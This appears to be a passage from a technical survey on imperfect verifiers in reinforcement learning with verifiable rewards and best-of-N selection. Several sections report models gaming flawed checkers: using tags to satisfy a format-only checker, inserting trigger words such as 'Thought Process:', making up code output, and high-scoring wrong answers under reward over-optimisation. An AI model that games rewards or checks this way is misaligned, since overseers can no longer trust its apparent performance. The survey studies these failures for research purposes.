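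Hou gives two reasons for the difference, the first of which is averaging. Random errors partly cancel over the 20,480 verdicts used in 80 training steps, but selection depends on the verdicts for a single question. If only one of the 32 candidates is correct and the checker reverses 10 percent of its verdicts, it will accept about three wrong candidates. A random pick among the accepted candidates is then correct about 27 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent if eight candidates are correct. A majority vote over the same 32 candidates, which needs no checker, scored 45.5 percent, well above selection with 30 percent of verdicts reversed.

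The other reason is that random reversals rescale the average reward without changing which outputs it favours. If η is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and the checker reverses verdicts with probability ε, the average reward is

(1 − 2ε)η + ε.

With ε = 0.1, correct outputs get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones get 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant ε but leaves the difference between correct and wrong outputs at 0.8 instead of 1. Hou argues that this shrinkage disappears when GRPO divides by the standard deviation and when Adam, the optimizer, scales each update by the size of recent gradients.

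The standard deviation doesn't do this, because each individual reward is still 0 or 1. In the coat problem, clean rewards gave each correct candidate an advantage of +1.73. With 10 percent of verdicts reversed, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.458, so the correct candidate's average advantage is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.458 = +1.31. Gupta and Joshi also note that dividing by the standard deviation adds its own factor. Adam can make up for a uniform shrinkage but not for the extra randomness, which is probably why training lost more of its gain at 30 percent.

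The format-only checker has a different problem, which more averaging can't fix. It rewards formatting instead of correct answers. The trained model used the required tags in 97 percent of its outputs, so it earned nearly the maximum reward while solving only about a quarter of the questions.

These results come from one small model and one kind of problem. Only one run used the exact checker, and a figure of 106 percent suggests that the variation between runs was larger than the effect of 10 percent noise. The two halves of the experiment also used different questions, so only the shares of the gain are comparable. Most importantly, Hou's reversals were random, so they followed no pattern that the model could learn.

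### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers usually make the same mistake on similar outputs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by using checkers with known faults to train models to add and subtract decimals. One checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python".

Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent for an accurate checker. The difference came from what else the model did when it used each word. It could put "Certainly" in front of an ordinary solution. With "python" it learned to write code and then make up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with

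C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain t,

where t is the trigger and the true advantage comes from an accurate checker. If a common trigger has a negative C(t), rewarding it tends to make training collapse. If C(t) is positive, accuracy tends to stop improving early. A rare trigger with a negative C(t) usually dies out.

The checker's initial error rate therefore doesn't predict how training turns out. Training stalled with one checker that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct number. When the researchers limited this range to one side, the checker made fewer errors at first, but training went worse, apparently because the checker pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

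Rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a model can't learn a subject if the checker rejects every answer in it.

In the runs that stalled, using an accurate checker on every tenth step was enough to keep the model improving, which would cut the cost of an expensive checker by 90 percent. Preventing collapse required using the accurate checker on every second step.

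Models can find such faults even when nobody planted them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against a language-model judge ended up writing "Thought Process:" as 94 percent of its outputs. But models don't learn to exploit every fault. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives already present in a deployed set of programming tests. In the survey's account of training with leaky tests of this kind, the training reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20. The errors did not spread over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the leaky tests.

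When the answer key is wrong, even a perfect comparison rewards a wrong answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats mistakes in the key as a more lasting problem than mistakes in the checker, which engineers can often repair. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong keys taken from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. They recommend tracking an independent, accurate measure of correctness alongside the reward throughout training.

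A rising test score doesn't show that the reward was sound, either. In an experiment the survey describes, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH subset by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain mostly disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME, and other model families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a run with random rewards is a useful control.

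### Should the labels train the generator or a selector?

The best-known comparison comes from programming contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra reinforcement learning on code and an elaborate selection system. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), it worked as follows:

- The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem.
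- It also wrote test inputs, and the software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
- A learned scoring function and the test results ranked the groups.
- The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

With the selection system, the model scored 213 points, while 50 random submissions would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The selection system thus closed only about 28 percent of the gap between 156 and 362.

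OpenAI then tested o3, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. These submissions scored 396 points.

Extra training on code raised o1's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1673 to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the rest of the selection system raised it to 2214. The o3 model reached 2724 without a selection system designed for programming.

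So additional training of the generator improved results more than selection did. But OpenAI did not publish the amount of training behind either system, so the comparison doesn't show which approach gains more per label. o3 had also learned to do some checking of its own, by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its fast solution.

Selection can still improve the results of a generator trained this way. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI reasoning model, with a system that groups and ranks the programs it writes. The combination achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the first by an open-weight model.

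A theoretical comparison gives some idea of when each approach should win. Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, studied the task of producing a string of T bits from n training examples. One learner imitates correct strings by supervised fine-tuning. The other learns to score strings and then picks the best of several from an unchanged generator. If the model is able to represent the correct rule, and only the last bit of the string counts, the error bounds grow roughly as

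fine-tuning: d log T / n

selection: d T log n / (n × −log(1 − α)),

where d measures the complexity of the rules under consideration and α is a lower limit on the generator's chance of success. Going from 100 to 1,000 bits multiplies the first bound by 1.5 and the second by 10. When α is small, halving it roughly doubles the bound for selection, and at zero selection fails completely. If the whole string counts rather than the last bit, most of the disadvantage from length disappears.

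The result can reverse if the model can't represent the correct rule. Selection may then succeed some of the time while fine-tuning always fails, even if the model can represent another rule that gives the right final bit. Selection can also learn faster when the example strings contain mistakes. The theory covers fine-tuning on good examples, not reinforcement learning, and good examples usually cost more than labels of right and wrong. But it suggests that training the generator becomes more attractive as models can represent more rules.

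Training a model to judge solutions can also make it better at solving problems. Chen and colleagues trained some models only to judge, and these solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Both kinds of training used the same number of labelled solutions per step, eight for each of 128 problems. Training to judge required more computation because the model had to write verdicts as well as solutions.

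Once the generator has had a lot of training, labels may also be more useful for training a selector than for training the generator further. Zhao and colleagues, for example, gained less from training Qwen3-1.7B further on their problems than from using those problems to train an aggregator. For a new task, it seems sensible to train the generator first, because the improvement applies to every answer without extra sampling, and to train a selector when progress slows.

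### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

This choice also depends on how training affects the generator's coverage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

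The researchers concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Unlike RLVR, training on a stronger model's solutions increased coverage.

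If this is right, RLVR teaches the model in advance to make some of the choices that a selector would otherwise make for each question. It could also reduce how much a selector can improve results. Microsoft's ThinkingBox results fit this pattern, since average success was higher after training but coverage over 20 attempts was slightly lower.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports this account. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.1 points with a single attempt and by about 4.8 points with four to 16 attempts, but the original model did better with 64. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised single-attempt accuracy from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge.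 The original model's 94.5 percent does show that for most of the problems, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that training narrows what a model can solve.

Scale may matter too. Tang and colleagues trained a model with a trillion parameters and tracked its coverage over 1,024 attempts. Coverage rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The early gains may still have come from solutions the original model would have found in far more than 1,024 attempts.

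Problems that a model never solves give GRPO no signal, so the model may need outside help to learn to solve them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with five models. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then ran ordinary GRPO on harder problems. Coverage rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

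Counting each model separately, the original models failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. After the combined training, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before. Results for ordinary RLVR also varied widely around the average. Coverage rose from 12.2 to 36.7 percent for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME but fell from 73.6 to 55.4 percent for a Llama model on the MATH subset.

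Some of these gains may reflect ability the model already had. Cai and colleagues report that the original Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues measured 76.3 percent for a model of the same name. The prompt or a short limit on output length probably held the model back in Cai's test. Hou's three examples in the prompt had a similar effect.

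Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the idea of sharpening more directly. They sampled from a Qwen3-4B model that had not been trained with RLVR, using the fourth power of each output's probability, rescaled to sum to one. This favours outputs that were already likely. For example, two outputs with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent would then have 84 and 16 percent. If RLVR only sharpened the model's existing distribution, this sampling should have produced much of the same gain.

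The sampling method helped a little on the MATH subset but not on 120 AIME problems, where RLVR had raised accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Favouring likely outputs also makes common mistakes more likely, such as the answer of 96 dollars in the coat problem, while RLVR makes the outputs that the checker accepts more likely. However, the sampling method also left 22.4 percent of the AIME outputs without a final answer, up from 12.2 percent.

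The researchers then had the untrained model write solutions, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35 percent of the gain. RLVR therefore seems to have changed a few decisions that redirected the rest of the solution, most of which the untrained model could write by itself.

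The mixture also kept more variety. It solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model, while their single-attempt accuracy was nearly the same. A selector would therefore have a correct answer to find on more problems, but the method runs both models for every token, so each candidate takes much more compute.

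## How far can an imperfect verifier take selection?

Coverage keeps rising as a system samples more candidates, but the verifier also has more wrong candidates to reject. If it accepts even a small share of them, accuracy levels off below coverage, and in some systems it eventually falls.

### Picking at random among the accepted candidates

The limit is easiest to calculate for a system that returns a random candidate from those the verifier accepts. Suppose the generator solves a question with probability p on each attempt. In Iyengar's notation, a is the probability that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate at all:

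a = TPR × p

s = a + FPR × (1 − p),

where TPR and FPR are the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates.

The system has something to return only if the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others the verifier accepted. Multiplying the two gives the probability of returning a correct answer:

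S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

For example, if p = 0.2, the true-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.1, then a = 0.18 and s = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so 69 percent of accepted candidates are correct. The last column of the table shows what the same verifier would achieve if it never accepted a wrong answer.

| Candidates | Coverage, % | Accuracy, % | Accuracy without false positives, % |
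|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 59.0 | 48.5 | 54.8 |
| 8 | 83.2 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
| 16 | 97.2 | 68.7 | 95.8 |
| 32 | 99.9 | 69.2 | 99.8 |

Accuracy can't pass 69 percent because extra samples make the verifier more likely to accept at least one answer but don't change the proportion of accepted answers that are right. With 16 candidates, the verifier accepts at least one 99 percent of the time, so nearly all the remaining failures are wrong answers that it accepted. With two candidates, false positives lower accuracy by only 1.5 points, so a test with few samples can overstate how well a verifier will do with many.

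The ceiling can be calculated from the odds that a candidate is correct, which are 1 to 4 before verification. Acceptance multiplies these odds by TPR/FPR, which is 9 here, so the ceiling is 9 to 4, or 69 percent. Raising the true-positive rate to 1 would lift the ceiling only to 71 percent, while halving the false-positive rate would lift it to 82 percent. On a harder question, with p = 0.02, the same verifier has a ceiling of 16 percent.

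For this reason, we have to apply the formula to each question separately and average the results. If p is 0.38 for half the questions and 0.02 for the other half, the average p is still 0.2, but the average ceiling is 50 percent. The formula also assumes that candidates for the same question are independent. A generator that keeps producing near-copies of one wrong answer breaks this assumption, and Iyengar warns that the formula's predictions may then be inaccurate, especially with many samples.

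### How strict should the verifier be?

With a single candidate, the formula reduces to S_1 = TPR × p, which is never higher than p. This explains why filtering the software-writing agent's only attempt cut its success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. Those figures imply that the verifier accepted about 77 percent of the correct patches.

As the number of candidates grows, rejecting correct ones matters less and accepting wrong ones matters more. The next table applies the formula to two invented settings of one verifier, on a question with p = 0.3. The lenient setting accepts 95 percent of correct candidates and 40 percent of wrong ones. The strict setting accepts 50 percent of correct candidates and 5 percent of wrong ones.

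| Candidates | No verifier, % correct | Lenient, % correct | Strict, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 29 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 41 | 27 |
| 4 | 30 | 49 | 45 |
| 8 | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 16 | 30 | 50 | 78 |

The best choice for the real agent followed the same pattern. Iyengar's planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

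A system can avoid choosing a threshold by returning the highest-scoring candidate. On the same agent data, this beat the best of three fixed thresholds at every number of attempts, with a lead of 4.4 points at 16 attempts. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among candidates at the very top of the score range. This limit can be higher or lower than the limit with a threshold, which is the share of correct answers among all accepted candidates.

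### A contest between the highest scores

Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies this condition to show when more samples help. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With many candidates, the result depends mostly on whether correct or wrong answers have more of the extremely high scores.

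Suppose both kinds of score follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln n).

The mean contributes the same amount at any n, while the contribution of the standard deviation keeps growing. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, their top score therefore starts out behind and eventually overtakes. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate crossover:

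n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Yano and colleagues measured these quantities for several reward models, which usually learn from preference rankings. One of them, RAMO, scored Llama-3-8B's answers to GSM8K problems. Correct answers had a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and wrong answers had a mean of −4.0 and a variance of 1.4. The standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.18, so n* is exp(1.44 / 0.467), or about 22. With 1,000 draws of each kind, the approximation gives a highest score of −0.2 for correct answers and 0.4 for wrong ones.

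This is a rough guide to where the danger begins, not to the best number of samples. The formula assumes equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and it is very sensitive to its inputs. The published means and variances are given to two significant digits, and rounding alone could put n* anywhere from about 10 to 56. For one of the Skywork reward models on the same answers, the formula gives a crossover well above a billion, so the problem would never arise in practice.

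The figures also pool scores from many problems, whereas best-of-N compares candidates for a single problem, so they can overstate how well a verifier will select. In Iyengar's agent data, a randomly chosen correct patch outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79 percent of the time when the two could be for different bugs, but only 75 percent of the time when both were for the same bug.

Even when correct answers have the wider spread, progress is slow. For a perfect selector and p = 0.2, going from 10 to 100 candidates cuts the failure rate from 11 percent to practically zero. With Gaussian scores, failures shrink roughly as

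n^−(r² − 1), where r = σ_c/σ_w,

apart from some slowly changing factors. If r is 1.2 and the means are equal, ten times as many candidates reduce failures by a factor of only about two and a half.

### Over-optimising a reward model

This kind of decline is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The score only approximates correctness, so a search that optimises it hard enough finds wrong answers that score well. Later papers usually cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) for this effect. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) summarise that paper's finding as a loss of true performance when a system optimises against a stand-in reward. OpenAI's 2021 verifier had already shown the same pattern on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy fell after 400 candidates.

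Yano and colleagues add that best-of-N keeps improving if most of the extreme scores belong to correct answers. But conditions in their data often favoured a decline. Correct answers had the higher mean score on 89 percent of problems, and on 71 percent of problems wrong answers also had the wider spread of scores.

The effect on overall accuracy was smaller than those percentages suggest. The team used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, on all problems and on those where the team identified reward hacking. It also shows a rule that stops sampling early.

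| Maximum candidates | All problems, % | All, with early stopping, % | Affected problems, % | Affected, with early stopping, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| 256 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2,048 | 38.7 | 38.3 | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| 8,192 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 |

Overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates because gains on other problems outweighed the losses. The collapse on the affected problems probably looks sharper than it would with fresh samples, because a draw of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 often includes the pool's highest-scoring answer. One bad answer can therefore decide the result for a problem.

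The stopping rule needs no correctness labels. After at least 32 candidates, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution is wider, the rule estimates n* and stops sampling once there are at least that many candidates. With this reward model, it used 28 percent fewer samples at the largest budget and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On the affected problems it recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, so it is more useful for saving computation than for preventing the decline. It also relies on correct answers having the higher mean score, which was false for 11 percent of problems.

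### Stronger generators against the same tests

Both limits depend on the generator as well as the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues studied this on HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They sampled programs until one passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong.

This limits how far a weak model can get by trying repeatedly. If the share of its accepted programs that are correct is lower than a strong model's single-attempt accuracy, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. This was true of many of the models when compared with one attempt by GPT-4o. The accepted but wrong programs were also worse in other ways, such as following instructions about variable names and comments less often than correct programs did.

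Iyengar found what sounds like the opposite, that wrong programs from stronger generators pass HumanEval's original tests more often, as in the earlier comparison of Vicuna-7B (1.5 percent) with GPT-4o (31 percent). Across 17 models, this pass rate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with ability, and across ten models on MBPP the correlation was 0.95. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong.

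Both findings can hold at once, because a strong model's wrong programs can be much more likely to pass the tests but also far less common. Suppose a weak model solves 5 percent of tasks and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass. In 1,000 attempts it produces 50 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so 22 percent of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model solves 87 percent of tasks and 31 percent of its wrong programs pass, it produces 870 correct programs and about 40 wrong ones that pass, so 4 percent of its passing programs are wrong.

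For verifiers that give a score, developers can correct most of this effect. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers from the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the 500-problem subset of MATH. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, this was true for only nine, about as many as expected by chance. The reward models had mostly been giving the larger model higher scores whether or not its answers were correct. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so developers have to write better tests instead.

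### Why a late acceptance is less trustworthy

Some systems sample one candidate at a time and return the first one the verifier accepts. For a question of known difficulty, an accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, no matter how many candidates were rejected before it. In the earlier example with eight candidates, the system returns a correct answer 63 percent of the time, a wrong one 28 percent of the time and nothing 9 percent of the time.

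If a wrong answer costs c times as much as a correct one is worth, the expected value is

(1 − (1 − s)^N) × (0.69 − 0.31c).

The second factor doesn't contain N, so more attempts always help if c is below 2.25, and the best choice is not to try at all if c is above 2.25. There would never be a reason to stop after, say, three attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that stopping early was often best, even when computation carried no penalty. On HumanEval, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. This is because nobody knows in advance how hard a task is, and each rejected program makes it more likely that the task is hard.

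They illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Fifty-eight percent of the tasks are easy, and the generator solves these 87 percent of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers give the following results.

| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Wrong answers among those accepted on this attempt |
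|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

After that, the share of wrong answers levels off at 63 percent, the rate for hard tasks alone. Almost all the easy tasks have left the pool by the third attempt, though the verifier is no worse than it was on the first. In this model, a developer should stop after two attempts if the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one, and after one if the harm is four times the benefit. If the harm is ten times the benefit, it is better not to use the generator at all. The effect varies between real models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong answers rose much more gradually, so it is worthwhile to allow more attempts.

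In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked the same effect in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts the generator needed before the verifier had accepted one and rejected another, then asked human experts and two language models to re-examine a random sample of the accepted solutions.

| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to experts | According to a 32B reasoning model | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
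|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

All three assessments show the share rising, although the models found far fewer errors than the experts. Rao and colleagues are concerned with lucky guesses, so some of these solutions probably reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. If so, a user who needs only the final number would be less affected than the experts' figures suggest. The paper also proves that the share must rise with the number of attempts if the verifier accepts every correct answer and has a fixed false-positive rate, and if all success rates are equally likely beforehand.

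The effect matters when accepted solutions become training data. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Sampling 16 solutions per problem instead of two tripled the number of pairs, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7 percent. On Qwen3-4B, the larger sample raised accuracy slightly, from 56.7 to 57.8 percent, so examples that take more sampling to find are not always harmful.

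### When more verdicts help and when they don't

Taking the majority of several verdicts on each candidate lowers the false-positive rate if judges accept each wrong answer less than half the time, but it makes any wrong answer that they accept more often than that more likely to pass. With nine independent verdicts, a wrong answer that judges accept 25 percent of the time would get a majority only about 5 percent of the time, while one that they accept 75 percent of the time would get a majority 95 percent of the time.

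Voting therefore helps the third of wrong MATH answers that fooled at least six of Iyengar's eight judges. Correct answers may gain from voting too. What matters for the ceiling is the ratio of the two rates. If T_k and F_k are the true- and false-positive rates of a majority of k verdicts, going from one verdict to k lowers the ceiling when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

On the MATH problems, using nine verdicts per candidate instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent (a factor of 1.05) and for correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent (a factor of 1.03). The extra verdicts lowered the ceiling on 61 percent of problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed. Measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra verdicts had little or no benefit.

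On GPQA, voting over nine verdicts helped the same judges, which accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 percent more correct ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grew with the number of candidates because false positives do more damage when there are more candidates to check.

Average error rates are not enough to predict the size of this difference. Iyengar's formula, applied to the judges' average error rates on GPQA, predicts gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, about two to three times the real ones. The averages don't reflect how the judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question. Using each calibration question's own candidates and verdicts gives predictions of 1.2, 3.3 and 4.6 points, very close to the measured gains.

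Generators share weaknesses as well. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, a small Google model, mostly fail on the same MATH problems, and their solve rates have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing candidates from both added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points it would add if their failures were independent.

### Measuring a small sample before choosing

The best number of candidates, threshold and number of verdicts therefore depend on the generator, the verifier and the task. Iyengar proposes measuring all three in a small pilot on tasks with known answers. A developer runs the generator on each task, typically 8 to 64 times, and records which candidates are correct and the verifier's verdicts on them. A program called SPLIT then fits the success formula, including how strongly errors are correlated, to these results. It predicts the success of every combination of available models, number of samples,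 number of verdicts and threshold that fits the budget, and chooses the best.

In most tests, Iyengar ran the pilot on half the tasks with 32 samples each and applied the resulting choices to the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost compared with the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets. The SPLIT figures are for its best-performing version, except in the first two rows, where it had only one full version.

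| Setting | SPLIT | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 12.35 (always use the strongest model) |
| Programming contests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 (strongest model); 3.74 (most accurate model for its cost) |
| MATH subset, model judges | 0.04 | 0.10 (one verdict); 1.69 (nine verdicts) |
| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | 2.58 (one verdict); 3.84 (nine verdicts) |
| Software bugs, agent attempts | 0.33 | 2.62 (threshold of 0.5); 3.58 (no verifier) |

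The 12-point loss in the first row is weak evidence about sensible practice. At small budgets, a single sample from the strongest model exceeded the whole budget, so the rule returned nothing, and any developer would have switched to a model that fit the budget. The other rows are better evidence, and they show that a rule's performance can depend on the setting. Relying on a single verdict, for example, is nearly perfect on the MATH subset but loses several points on GPQA.

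SPLIT does well partly because it only has to rank the options. Overestimating every option by five points would not change which one it picks. On the programming contests, its worst prediction at a given budget was off by 3.2 to 8.5 points on average, but its choices lowered the score by only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

The pilot can also help decide when to stop sampling. If a system picks at random among accepted candidates, it gains nothing by sampling after the first acceptance, because later accepted candidates are no more likely to be correct. In simulations on the programming contests, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate and used 5 to 25 percent less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks, and choosing the model again after each rejection, raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points over a fixed plan.

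The method has clear weak points:

- On the programming contests, its advantage over always using the strongest model was within the noise. When the cost of a sample depended little or not at all on the model's size, the strongest model beat it by about half a point.
- Its results depend on choosing the right model of the verifier. On the software bugs, a version that assumed the same error rates for every bug lost 2.36 points instead of 0.33. Letting the program choose between versions gave 0.56.
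- It is less good at predicting exact success rates. For agents that return the patch with the highest score, its predictions were off by 3.3 points on average, while simply extending the curve from the pilot was off by 1.6.
- Those agent tests covered at most 16 attempts per bug, because no public dataset that Iyengar found had many more by the same agent.

The pilot also has to resemble the system in use. When Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest software agents to predict the results of recent ones, every method's predictions were far too low. A developer who upgrades the generator should therefore repeat the measurement.

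How practical this is depends on how long the labels take to produce. A pilot with 70 tasks and 32 samples each, as for the programming contests, needs 2,240 labels. A checker can produce these in an hour or two, but an expert who took ten minutes per label would need more than 370 hours.

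## What can replace the labels when correct answers are hard to obtain?

When every label takes an expert ten minutes, developers look for a signal that is quicker to get. They can grade answers against a checklist, combine several unreliable verifiers, use labels from easier tasks, or reward a model when its answers to the same question agree. All of these methods still depend on some known answers, and the results tend to get worse when fewer are available.

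### Grading against a checklist

A rubric is a list of criteria written for one task. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and software turns the verdicts into a reward. This helps because "does the answer tell a parent to call a doctor?" is an easier question than "is this a good answer?"

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question while looking at a reference answer. The model marked each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.8). The reward is

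r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer earns the weight of a pitfall by avoiding it.

Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C, a fever that needs urgent medical attention. The table shows an invented rubric and two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
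|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care now | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Mentions feeding and fluids | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids suggesting aspirin | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 1.8 / 3.1 = 0.58 | 2.1 / 3.1 = 0.68 |

Answer B gets the higher reward although it leaves out the most important instruction. Alternatively, the judge can read all the rubric's criteria together and give the answer a single rating, which avoids fixed weights.

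Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that grades health advice against criteria written by physicians. The trained model scored 0.249 when the reward was an overall rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. It scored up to 0.298 when the reward was the weighted sum, and up to 0.319 when it was the single rating based on the rubric. The conference version, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with using overall ratings. The first version reported 28 and 13 percent. Its 28 percent gain on HealthBench corresponds to seven points on a 100-point scale, while its best GPQA score varied by about four points between runs, so the HealthBench result is more reliable.

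How much of this comes from the reference answers? Another experiment in the first version compared rewards on a different HealthBench split.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0.239 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 0.317 |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 0.320 |
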